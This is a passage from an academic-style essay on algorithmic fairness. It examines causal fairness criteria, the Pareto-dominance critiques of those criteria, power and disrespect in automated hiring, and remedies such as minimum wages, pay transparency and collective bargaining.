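None of these methods settles a disagreement about what ought to count. Ilvento assumes a single arbiter, or arbiters who all agree. In the case of the firm, an arbiter who regards haggling as a normal part of work might put a man and a woman 0.13 apart, while one who cares only about productivity would put them 0 apart. Averaging their answers would allow a wage gap of 0.2, half the actual gap, and neither arbiter thinks a gap of that size is right. Even an arbiter with no explicit bias might have absorbed the norm against women negotiating,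 and find it natural that women are paid less when they ask for less.

### Whether race and sex can change on their own

A more radical objection is that the causal criteria rest on a mistaken view of what race and sex are. Causal models normally assume modularity, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for sex, because many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status.

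Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causal models, treats the direct effect of sex on admission as discrimination and separates it from the effect that passes through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that these effects can't be separated so neatly, because part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject.

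They compare this to being Catholic. An individual Catholic can skip Mass and still be Catholic. But if every Catholic replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, Catholicism itself would have changed, and it might no longer affect people's lives in the same way. A modular model, however, would leave Catholicism's other effects unchanged.

In another of their examples, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. They would gain social meaning if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. So sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social patterns that a causal model treats as mere effects of sex.

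Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had made a similar case about race. She argues that anyone who imagines changing a person's race and nothing else must reduce race to skin colour or some other outward sign. This is separate from the objection that nobody can change a person's race in practice. She thinks a history of slavery, colonisation and segregation created racial categories. She also calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, which both describes and evaluates an action. Recognising discrimination therefore requires an account of the social practices that make up race and a moral theory of how people should be treated in light of them.

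This objection applies to the firm that pays what people ask. An auditor who allows sex to affect pay through what people ask for compares a woman who asks for 1.1 with a man who asks for 1.1. If the expectation that women will ask for little is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, the auditor concludes that sex makes no difference to pay after leaving part of her sex out of the comparison.

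However, the objection is an incomplete guide to auditing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing diagrams of a social category's effects with diagrams of the practices that make up the category. Such a diagram could show that modest wage demands are part of womanhood, but not what the firm should pay. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that a moral theory is also needed.

### Changing the signal instead

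Defenders of causal models reply that the usual tests for discrimination don't require anyone to change race itself. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) discusses an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with stereotypically black or white names and found that the names affected how many callbacks the applicants got. The experimenters kept the qualifications the same and changed a signal of race, the name, to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race.

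Weinberger defends such tests with an example that Kohler-Hausmann used against them. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann says that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the point, which is the hierarchy. Weinberger agrees that dressing a commoner in a cape wouldn't explain the hierarchy, but argues that it would be a good way to find out whether pedestrians treat Royals differently.

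He adds that something can depend on social practices without being the same as its outward signs. Social practices determine how much more an original painting is worth than a near-perfect forgery, but a false certificate doesn't turn a forgery into an original. We could test the effect of authenticity on price by labelling an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offered.

Weinberger accepts that counterfactual tests sometimes depend on moral choices. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If we compare him with a woman married to a man, who would have kept her job, we conclude that he was fired because of his sex. But if we instead compare him with a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired, we conclude that he wasn't. Choosing between these comparisons requires deciding whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex,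 and why the law protects people from sex discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the same problem affects ordinary studies of how decision-makers perceive race. They cite evidence that black-sounding names also lead people to form beliefs about income and criminal records. A researcher who specifies applicants' incomes and criminal records, to make the applicants otherwise identical, has assumed either that these beliefs aren't part of perceiving race or that acting on them wouldn't be discriminatory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend these assumptions, and don't think that testing for discrimination is impossible.

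Bernstein's *Social Dependence*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, supports part of the counterfactual approach. She considers statements about what life would have been like in another social group, such as a driver's remark that a police stop would have frightened them more if they had been black. Some philosophers think that a person couldn't have belonged to a different race, which would make the "if" clause impossible. Bernstein argues that some of these statements are still true in a meaningful way. Her argument helps show that counterfactual fairness is coherent, but an auditor still needs to know which of the person's other features would have been different.

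Weinberger seems right about tests of how a decision-maker reacts to a particular applicant. If two otherwise identical CVs get different responses because of the names on them, we have good evidence of discrimination without settling what race is. But the firm that pays what people ask would pass this test, because it would offer the same wage if an auditor changed the name on an application from Mary to Mark and left the requested wage at 1.1. The auditor would see the gap if they also raised the request to 1.5. Choosing between these experiments requires a moral view about whether the firm may take advantage of the norm, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would predict.

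### When everyone prefers a policy that violates the criterion

Enforcing causal criteria can also have bad results. Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. The people who set its policy all want to admit students who will graduate, and some also want more students from an underrepresented group. Each of them values admitting an applicant with features $x$ at

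$$u(x)=P(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf 1\{x\text{ is in the underrepresented group}\}$$

where $\lambda$ is zero or more and varies from person to person. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another one that every one of them prefers.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness or a causal version of equalised odds is strongly Pareto dominated. The causal version of equalised odds compares applicants who would graduate if admitted across groups, and does the same for those who wouldn't. The exceptions are coincidences that a small random change in the population would remove.

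The theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on who is worth admitting at all, so that they disagree only about how to weigh one group against another. It also assumes that each group includes some people worth admitting, and that the value of admitting each applicant is spread out smoothly, without a large cluster of applicants at exactly the same value. Path-specific fairness requires further technical conditions.

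The reason is clearest for the causal version of equalised odds with two groups. Any policy that isn't dominated admits the best applicants from each group, so it consists of one cut-off for each group. If future graduates from both groups must be admitted at the same rate, one cut-off determines the other, and the number of places then fixes both. With both cut-offs fixed, the groups' admission rates among people who wouldn't graduate can be equal only by luck.

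In the college example, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores. For the applicant with the best chance of admission, the criterion requires that chance to equal the average chance of all the people this applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it is at the maximum. If a change of race could have led to any test score, then everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have it too.

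An invented example shows how much can be lost this way. A college has 50 places and 100 applicants, 50 from each group. Strong applicants have a 90% chance of graduating, and weak ones 50%. Group a has 25 strong applicants, and group b, which is underrepresented, has 10.

| | Equal chance for everyone | 24 strong from group a, 10 strong and 16 weak from group b |
|---|---|---|
| Places for group b | 25 | 26 |
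| Expected graduates | 32 | 38.6 |

Anyone who wants more graduates, more diversity or both should prefer the second policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100,000 applicants. Each causal criterion they examined left the college with fewer graduates and fewer students from the underrepresented group than it could have had otherwise.

There are exceptions, such as if changing an applicant's race always moved their score by the same number of points. The college could then satisfy the criterion by setting the two groups' cut-offs that many points apart. Another causal criterion requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Policies that satisfy it are dominated in some common cases, but not always.

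*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to criteria that don't use causal models, and recommends judging policies by their consequences. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes, for which screening places aren't scarce. Screening is worthwhile if a patient's risk is above 1.5%. A model that ignores race estimates a 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15%, but about 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. If doctors relied on this model, nearly 14% of all Asian patients would go unscreened even though they could expect to benefit from a test.

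These are strong reasons not to impose causal criteria mechanically. But the theorem covers only people who judge admissions by their results. No $\lambda$ expresses the view that it is unjust for an applicant to lose a place because of race, even under a policy that produces more graduates from every group. Such a policy may also be illegal, since it can require a different cut-off for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

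The theorem is not an argument against equal pay at the firm that pays what people ask, because it concerns yes-or-no decisions about applicants of differing value, and the firm's workers are all equally productive. If the firm employs as many men as women, it could pay everyone 1.3 at the same total cost, provided the men would accept it.

### Comparisons that leave out the firm

Even when satisfying a causal criterion requires no sacrifice, the criterion may not match what egalitarians care about. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan describe students whom the authorities assign at random to two racially integrated high schools, only one of which teaches pre-law courses. A law school then admits applicants largely based on those courses. Race doesn't affect anyone's chances, so the law school satisfies counterfactual fairness, but the students at the other school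 never had a fair opportunity. In the opposite case, an internship requires fluent Spanish, which all applicants could have studied at school. Hispanic applicants who speak it at home do better on the language test, so the employer violates counterfactual fairness even though everyone had the chance to qualify.

If the norm against negotiating spreads to men, so that everyone asks for 1.1, the firm satisfies every criterion in the table, as it does with Fish and Stark's single low offer. Women are no better off, each man loses 0.4, and the firm keeps nine-tenths of the surplus from every worker. The individual and causal criteria could detect the norm only while it affected some people more than others.

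A defender could extend the causal approach by treating an applicant's outside option as a protected attribute. The firm could then no longer pay someone less because they lacked alternatives. This would detect a wrong that comparisons between men and women can miss, and it is close to Fish and Stark's worry about the candidate whom everyone believes to have poor prospects. But the firm could still comply by offering 0.5 to everyone, because changing an applicant's sex, race or prospects in a model leaves the firm's power to set the wage unchanged.

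## Power, status and disrespect that the criteria do not measure

A firm has power over applicants before it makes anyone an offer, because it decides what its software selects for. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that the leading fairness criteria take this choice for granted. The criteria require equal treatment for people of equal merit, but in practice "merit" means usefulness to whoever runs the algorithm.

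### Fair by the firm's own standard

Suppose a qualified worker is worth 1 to a firm, an unqualified worker is worth nothing, and hiring anyone costs $c$, between 0 and 1. A firm that could identify qualified applicants perfectly would maximise its profit by hiring all of them and nobody else. Kasy and Abebe point out that this firm would satisfy predictive parity, because everyone it hired would be qualified, whatever their group. It would also satisfy equalised odds. A firm can violate these criteria only if it acts on prejudice, measures merit badly or predicts it imperfectly.

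Hardt and colleagues designed equalised odds to allow perfectly accurate decisions. Kasy and Abebe see this as a weakness, because nobody can then use the criterion to criticise a firm's goals.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, extends the result to firms that predict almost perfectly. Let $R$ be the profit per applicant that a firm loses through its mistakes. The gap between two groups' true positive rates is then at most

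$$\frac{R}{\min(c,\,1-c)}\left(\frac{1}{P(A=a,Y=1)}+\frac{1}{P(A=b,Y=1)}\right)$$

For example, if hiring costs 0.5, the groups are equally large and half of each is qualified, a firm that loses 4% of the highest possible profit can have a gap of at most 16 percentage points. Kasy's conclusion that profit maximisation implies fairness is true only of firms that make very few mistakes. In Coate and Loury's market, firms with an imperfect test maximised their profits by hiring 40% of the unskilled workers in one group and none in the other, which violates equalised odds.

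The result also doesn't cover statistical parity, which Kasy and Abebe set apart because it ignores merit.

An example from Kasy shows why the choice of objective matters. A company uses software to promote the employees who will add most to its profits. The software passes over Lakisha because it predicts that she will have children, and Jamal because it predicts that he will care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the software isn't biased, since it maximises profits as intended. If its predictions are accurate enough, neither predictive parity nor equalised odds gives Lakisha and Jamal grounds for complaint. Yet the company decided that merit includes being available outside normal hours, and Lakisha and Jamal had no say in that decision.

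### Fairer decisions, greater inequality

Kasy and Abebe argue that the criteria allow any inequality that merit explains, and do not measure inequalities outside the algorithm or within groups. For each problem, they give an example of a change that makes decisions fairer as measured by predictive parity but increases inequality.

To see how merit can justify inequality, suppose a firm knows only which group each applicant belongs to. In one group 80% are qualified and in the other 60%, and hiring is cheap enough for the firm to hire everyone. Hiring everyone violates predictive parity. The firm then buys software that identifies qualified applicants perfectly, and hires only them. Predictive parity now holds, but if the groups are equally large, 30% of the applicants lose jobs they would have had without the software.

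In the example about inequality outside the algorithm, firms receive a subsidy for hiring members of a disadvantaged group. Half of each group is qualified. Members of the advantaged group start out one unit better off, and a job is also worth one unit. With the subsidy, firms hire everyone in the disadvantaged group and the qualified half of the other, so everyone ends up with at least one unit. Without it, firms hire only qualified people, and a quarter of the population ends up with nothing. Predictive parity and equalised odds favour ending the subsidy. Statistical parity does too, because firms would then hire half of each group.

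Kasy and Abebe illustrate inequality within groups with a hypothetical law that requires predictive parity, which here means that the workers hired from each group must have the same average productivity. In one group, equal numbers of workers have a productivity of 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the other, half have a productivity of 1 and half of 2. Hiring a worker costs 0.7, so the firm hires everyone whose productivity is at least 1. The workers it hires average 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The firm can comply by dropping everyone in the second group whose productivity is 1. This raises that group's average to 2, but half of the group lose their jobs and nobody gains one.

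### Risk scores and time in jail

Kasy and Abebe also used the COMPAS data from Broward County to estimate how different risk scores would affect defendants' time in jail. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In one, they lowered every black defendant's score and raised every white defendant's score by one point. In the other, they gave the highest score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the lowest to everyone else. A score above 4 counts as high.

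| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with a high score | 49% | 59% | 52% |
| White defendants with a high score | 47% | 35% | 40% |
| High-scoring black defendants who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| High-scoring white defendants who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean jail time, black defendants | 49.1 days | 53.0 days | 65.9 days |
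| Mean jail time, white defendants | 36.9 days | 29.5 days | 42.9 days |
| Racial gap in mean jail time | 12.2 days | 23.5 days | 23.0 days |
| Interquartile range of jail time | 23.8 days | 25.0 days | 59.9 days |

From left to right, the scores come closer to predictive parity and finally achieve it. In Kasy and Abebe's figures, the racial gap in mean jail time nearly doubles between the adjusted and the actual scores, then shrinks slightly with perfect prediction, although they say that inequality between the races grows at every step. Perfect prediction also more than doubles the interquartile range, the distance between the defendants a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the distribution.

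These estimates support the case against predictive parity more than a case against fairness criteria in general. The adjusted scores have the smallest racial gap in jail time and nearly satisfy statistical parity, since 49% of black defendants and 47% of white defendants receive a high score. A regulator concerned about that gap could have got close to the right answer by using statistical parity, the simplest of the fairness criteria.

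The estimates also depend on treating scores as if they were random among defendants with the same race, sex, age, criminal record and type of charge, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. If something else about a defendant led to both a higher score and a longer time in jail, they would have overestimated the effect of the score. Jail time is also something that a society distributes, so although the table shows that an auditor who looks only at scores can miss an important unequal distribution, it doesn't measure anyone's power.

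### Whose interests a rule serves

For power, Kasy and Abebe propose a different measure, which they call implied welfare weights. An auditor starts with the decisions and works out how much each person's interests would have to count for those decisions to be the best ones for society. Let $g(x)$ be the average gain from being selected for people with features $x$, $c$ the cost of selecting someone, and $\omega(x)$ the weight on that person's gain. The weights must satisfy

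$$\omega(x)\,g(x)>c\ \text{ for people selected},\qquad \omega(x)\,g(x)<c\ \text{ for people refused}$$

Suppose hiring someone costs 1. One applicant has a good job and would gain 2 from a new one, while an unemployed applicant would gain 8. A firm hires only the first. For this to be the best choice, the weight on the first applicant's gain must be above 0.5 and the weight on the second's below 0.125. The firm is acting as if a gain to the first applicant mattered more than four times as much as an equal gain to the second, even if it never thought about either applicant's welfare.

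This measure can detect the bad deal in Fish and Stark's hiring game. A candidate who accepts 0.5 when another employer would have paid 1.5 loses 1 by taking the job, so no positive weight on the candidate's interests could justify hiring them at that wage. To calculate this, an auditor would have to find out what other employers would pay, which the fairness criteria don't require.

The implied weights show who benefits from decisions, which can differ from who controls them. The servant of a kind master would have a high implied weight, but the master would still control how the servant is treated. Kasy and Abebe come closer to the complaint about unequal relations when they ask who owns the data and who chooses the objective.

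*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) discusses a study of Uber, where software sets drivers' pay. The study attributed the gap between men's and women's earnings to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor customers discriminated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think this conclusion relies on too narrow an idea of discrimination. Women may leave the platform sooner because customers harass them. They may also face more disapproval for driving fast and avoid lucrative routes that feel unsafe.

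Comparing average earnings reveals this gap, and a causal model might trace it to harassment. But neither would measure the power that writing the pay formula gives the company over drivers of both sexes.

### Performing for software

Hiring software can also lower applicants' standing. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the way some employers automate hiring shows little regard for applicants' interests. These employers use one-way video interviews, in which applicants record answers to fixed questions for software to assess, and games that test how long someone waits before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan thinks it demeans applicants to have their prospects depend on how well they "perform for a robot", even if the software treats every race and sex alike.

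Employers mostly use automated interview tools to fill jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build the tools. Narayanan argues that no fairness definition can detect this difference, because each definition usually applies to a single system. That is a fair criticism of how auditors work, but an auditor could pool data from many employers, treat being sent to an automated interview as the decision, and compare applicants for low-paid and well-paid jobs. This audit would still not measure the insult of having to perform for software, because employers could pass it by making the engineers do the same.

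Narayanan also doubts that the hiring tools work. Journalists found that Retorio, a video-analysis product, gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same video. Vendors advertise that they have passed bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let outsiders test whether their scores predict performance at work.

A recent experiment gives employers a better defence. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to a one-way interview, a live online interview or no interview. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then assessed the recorded answers. The tool's scores generally predicted applicants' labour-market success a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. The share of women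 on its shortlists was also over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of underrepresented minorities was over 7 points higher.

But an audit of the shortlists would miss the applicants who dropped out of the same experiment. About 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview, compared with roughly 68% when there was a live interview and 40% when they had to record answers alone in a one-way interview. Some of the best-qualified applicants were among those who left, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview. In a separate experiment with over 600 people, Avery and colleagues found that participants thought one-way interviews were less fair and expected more competition. So some applicants may have left because they felt badly treated, and others because they thought their chances were poor.

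One-way interviews also let firms save time by using more of the applicants' time. In the hiring experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), an AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the people invited completed it. At that rate, if a firm invited 1,000 people, the 250 who took part would between them spend nearly 150 unpaid hours on interviews that no recruiter had to conduct. The study doesn't show how many would have attended an interview with a person, so the low completion rate isn't evidence against AI in particular.

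### What applicants say about it

Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, studied Reddit discussions of one-way AI interviews and interviewed 17 people who had done them. Many felt nobody had listened. One described "performing to silence", and another thought the outcome had been decided before he spoke. Some non-native English speakers saw the software transcribe their answers wrongly, and one said this made him feel small.

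Disrespect was the theme of 44% of the entries in the r/antiwork forum but only 14% in r/careerguidance, where a quarter of the entries accepted or welcomed the interviews. People who post about job interviews on Reddit probably aren't typical applicants, and 14 of the 17 interviewees were students, so the study provides little evidence about the low-paid workers who most concern Narayanan.

Better evidence about those workers comes from the Philippines. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that the study covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and they offered jobs to 12% more of the applicants interviewed by AI than of those interviewed by humans.

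The applicants don't seem to have felt demeaned. They rated the interview and the recruiter about equally well whether an AI or a human interviewed them, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Chicago Booth reports that when applicants could choose, about 80% picked the AI, perhaps because it seemed more objective or was available at any time. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment involved only one recruitment company, and that some applicants refused the AI interview or ran into technical failures.

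Jabarian and Henkel's voice agents held a live conversation, while participants in Sakib and colleagues' study had to talk to a camera. This may explain much of the difference. One Reddit user wrote that people were resisting the disrespect of the one-way format, not AI, and one interviewee would have preferred "a smart bot" to a rude recruiter. Narayanan's objection therefore seems strongest against interviews in which applicants get no response, and weaker against automated interviews in general.

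An interview process can be popular and still exclude a minority of applicants. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers describe being instantly rejected by systems whose standards they couldn't fully perceive or understand. One said that their worth as a human being had come to depend on getting through "a series of automated gateways" that had nothing to do with the job.

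### No one to appeal to

A person's interests also count for less if nobody has to listen to their objection when a decision is wrong. Narayanan's example is automated systems that accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system led the cabinet to resign. A system that wrongly accused the same share of innocent people in every group could satisfy equalised odds even if the accused had no way to clear their names.

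Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still have objected to jailing defendants for crimes they hadn't yet committed, or to using scores that defendants couldn't understand or challenge. *Not all biases are bad* argues that using medical software in ways that undermine equal respect among patients is unjust, even if the software isn't biased in a technical sense. It can also be unjust to dismiss people's worries about how an algorithm is used.

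Narayanan concludes that calling an algorithm fair because of its statistical properties is close to a category error, since fairness belongs to the whole institution that makes the decisions. This goes a little too far. He credits fairness campaigners with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool that was biased against women. Statistics about the tool were enough to show that something was wrong, although they could not have shown that Amazon's hiring was just.

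### Stereotypes and erasure

Software can also affect how much people respect a group, without making any decision about its members. Kong contrasts allocative harms, in which a system denies people money or opportunities, with representational harms, in which it reinforces a group's inferior status. Kong divides the second kind into four:

- **Stereotyping:** translation software turned the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor", and the equivalent sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse".
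- **Demeaning:** when Kong's team asked South Korean language models for a murder story about a Pakistani and a Canadian, the Pakistani was always the culprit.
- **Erasing:** face recognition worked poorly for black women, and an image search for lesbian weddings mostly returned heterosexual ones.
- **Reifying:** airport body scanners require staff to classify every passenger as male or female, and often trigger extra checks on people who are neither.

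Kong connects the first two harms mainly to what Anderson calls hierarchies of esteem, and the last two to hierarchies of standing. On this account, even statistically accurate stereotypes can be harmful. Most chief executives are men, but software that always depicts them as men encourages people to expect men to hold positions of power.

The fairness criteria can detect some of these problems. The problem with face recognition is a difference in error rates, which equalised odds is designed to detect. Kong also cites a study in which language models refused to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed the same sentence about John by having him fly to Hawaii. Researchers found this by changing only the name, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with CVs.

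The criteria do not measure the meaning of an output. Image-tagging software has labelled black people as gorillas, a comparison with a long history in racist propaganda. If the software made this mistake equally often with white people, its error rates would be equal, but the mistake would still be far more degrading to black people. For the same reason, Kong argues that balancing outputs is a poor remedy. When Google tried to make its Gemini model's images more diverse, the model produced an Asian Nazi soldier and a black woman as Pope. These images improved the proportions but were no more respectful to anyone.

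The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane develops a broader version of this criticism, which she calls relational ethics. As *Five views on the foundations of data science* summarises it, statistical biases reflect real patterns in how people treat one another, so there is no single correct, unbiased answer for engineers to find. Even the decision to model existing data as they are reflects someone's values. *Understanding AI and power* adds that Birhane wants ethics to start from the experience of the people algorithms affect most.

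Birhane's approach would have drawn attention to the blind job seekers much sooner than a comparison of hiring rates would have. But people's experiences can conflict. Applicants in the Philippines mostly chose the AI interviewer, while many Reddit users found automated interviews insulting. An employer who listened to both groups would still have to decide what to do. People who are used to poor treatment may also complain less about it.

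### Can disrespect be counted?

A distributive egalitarian could answer that these harms call for better measurements, since the usual criteria count only decisions and errors. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi provide a framework for this in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*. It assesses a decision by its utility, meaning how good or bad the consequences are for the person concerned. It first checks whether individuals get what they should, such as equal utility or at least some minimum. No real system achieves this perfectly, so it then checks whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups than others.

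In Fish and Stark's hiring game, a firm that offers everyone 0.5 fails the first check if the minimum required payoff is positive, but it passes the second because every group falls short by the same amount.

The two checks can also reveal some harms to standing. Suppose that 95 sighted applicants can complete an automated interview and five blind applicants cannot. An employer might be satisfied that 95% of applicants had an adequate chance, but the second check would show that all the others were blind. Hertweck and colleagues warn against comparing only group averages, because a few very high scores can hide many people who fall below the minimum. Applicants' average ratings of an interview could hide low ratings in the same way.

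Hertweck and colleagues mention that some egalitarians want equality in how people relate to one another, but they don't suggest counting disrespect as part of utility. An auditor could start by recording how many applicants drop out, how much of their time the process takes, whether they feel that anyone listened, and how many can appeal. Avery and colleagues have already measured how many applicants drop out.

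Kong rejects the idea that equality could mean distributing respect equally, for two reasons. The first is that esteem and standing are relationships between people, so nobody can divide them up. The second is that respect should be equal because people are moral equals, which is already a relational principle. The first reason is not very convincing, because we can count how often people meet with contempt without thinking of contempt as something to distribute. The second is stronger, but it concerns why disrespect is wrong, and an auditor could measure disrespect without settling that.

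Unused power is harder to measure. Two firms might offer the same wages, interviews and appeals, and get equally good ratings from applicants, even though only one is free to abolish its appeals. Hertweck and colleagues agree that fairness metrics leave out power structures of this kind. To tell the two firms apart, an auditor would have to find out what each is allowed to do, not just how it has treated applicants so far.

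## Requirements that could prevent unequal relations

A better audit might show how much power a firm has over its applicants, but it wouldn't reduce that power. To reduce it, a government or a union has to change what firms must pay or negotiate, what applicants know, or how well people can live if they turn a job down.

### A floor under wages

In Fish and Stark's hiring game, the candidate breaks even at a wage of 1. Any legal minimum wage above 1 therefore ends blatant unfairness, whatever the firm and the candidate believe about other employers, and even if the candidate's prospects really are poor. Fish and Stark present this as a very simple version of Anderson's view that equal relations need some material equality, because elites otherwise gain too much influence.

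A minimum wage of 1.01 would barely constrain an elite, though, since the firm could still keep 0.99 of a surplus of 1. A minimum of 1.5 would split the surplus equally, but the regulator could set it only by knowing what the job is worth to the firm. If another job were worth 6 to the firm instead of 2, a wage of 1.5 would give the candidate only a tenth of the surplus. To guarantee candidates half the surplus, the regulator would need a different minimum for every job, and firms would have a reason to understate what the work was worth.

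The game can't show job losses, the usual drawback of a minimum wage, because every candidate creates the same surplus. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) studied 138 increases in American states and found that the number of low-wage jobs stayed about the same over the next five years. Much larger increases could have different effects.

In Kamp and Fish's market, a minimum for each group's average limits what firms can keep, but it does less to reduce the gap between the two groups of candidates. The table applies their conditions to the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a $\tau$ of 0.3 and equally large groups. It discards every equilibrium in which either group averages less than the minimum. An actual law would also change the game itself, as with equal treatment.

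| Minimum average share for candidates | Most that firms can keep if they pay both groups alike | Largest gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With a minimum of 0.5, one group could still average 0.85. When firms earn less from the badly paid group, they gain less by walking away from the other group, which can then ask for more. A regulator who objects to both gaps would need statistical parity as well as a minimum.

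### Telling people what others earn

Better information is the obvious remedy for a candidate who accepts 0.5 without knowing that other employers would pay 1.5. If other employers would also pay only 0.5, accurate information would only confirm that the candidate can't get a better offer. Information also wouldn't help in Kamp and Fish's market, where everyone already knows what leaving is worth.

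The most encouraging evidence comes from an American online platform for engineering jobs, where candidates state the salary they want before firms bid for them. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, found that women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable CVs and received bids 2.2% lower. The difference in requested salaries explained the whole gap in bids.

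In mid-2018 the platform changed the form for some candidates so that the box, previously empty, already contained the median bid for similar candidates. The gaps in requests, bids and final offers fell to zero, and women did not receive fewer bids or offers as a result. This closely resembles the example of the firm that pays what people ask, and it suggests that a small change can undo a norm against asking for more. But these candidates were engineers whom several firms might want to hire. And if the median bid for similar candidates were 0.5, the suggested amount would also be 0.5.

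Letting co-workers compare pay can have the opposite effect. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, compared wages before and after American state laws began protecting private-sector workers' right to tell one another what they earn. They found that the laws lowered wages by about 2%. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, thirteen states had passed such laws before federal policy extended the same right to workers on government contracts in 2016.

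Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's explanation is that a raise for one worker becomes expensive when the others hear about it. Suppose ten workers each earn 1.2 and are each worth 2 to the firm, and a rival offers one of them 1.5. If pay is secret, matching the offer costs the firm 0.3, less than the 0.8 it would lose if the worker left and nobody replaced them. If pay is public and the other nine demand the same raise, matching costs 3, so the firm lets the worker go. The firm's refusal to match is credible because everyone knows this.

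Wages fell least where individual workers already had little bargaining power. So this kind of transparency would probably do little to harm or help the badly paid candidate in Fish and Stark's game.

Denmark tried a different policy in 2006, when it required some firms to report pay separately for men and women. Columbia Business School's *Wage transparency works* reports that the gender pay gap in about 1,000 of these firms fell by 7% relative to firms not covered by the law, to 17.6%. The published version of the study, *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022), puts the reduction at 13% and finds that it came mainly from slower wage growth for men. An employer could still count the smaller gap as a success under statistical parity.

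Microeconomic Insights suggests publishing salaries across firms instead, because workers would learn what other firms pay without setting off demands among their colleagues. Fish and Stark's candidate lacks this information. Publishing it could also help employers settle on a common low wage. Kamp and Fish describe how this might work in rental housing. If enough landlords trust an algorithm's estimate of the market rent and charge it, the estimate becomes the market rent.

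### Bargaining together and setting the rules

Fish and Stark define blatant unfairness by the moves that players can make within a game, and they add that the most powerful moves change the game itself. Employers usually make these moves. For example, a ride-hailing company can rewrite its pay formula overnight, while drivers can only decide whether to keep driving.

Collective bargaining gives workers such a move. Suppose all the applicants in Fish and Stark's game publicly agree not to work for less than 1.5. The firm can no longer replace anyone for less, so it gains nothing by offering less. Unlike information, the agreement helps people whose individual prospects are poor, because it changes those prospects. The agreement is harder to maintain when jobs are scarce. With 60 jobs for 100 applicants, each of the 40 left without work would gain by accepting 1.1.

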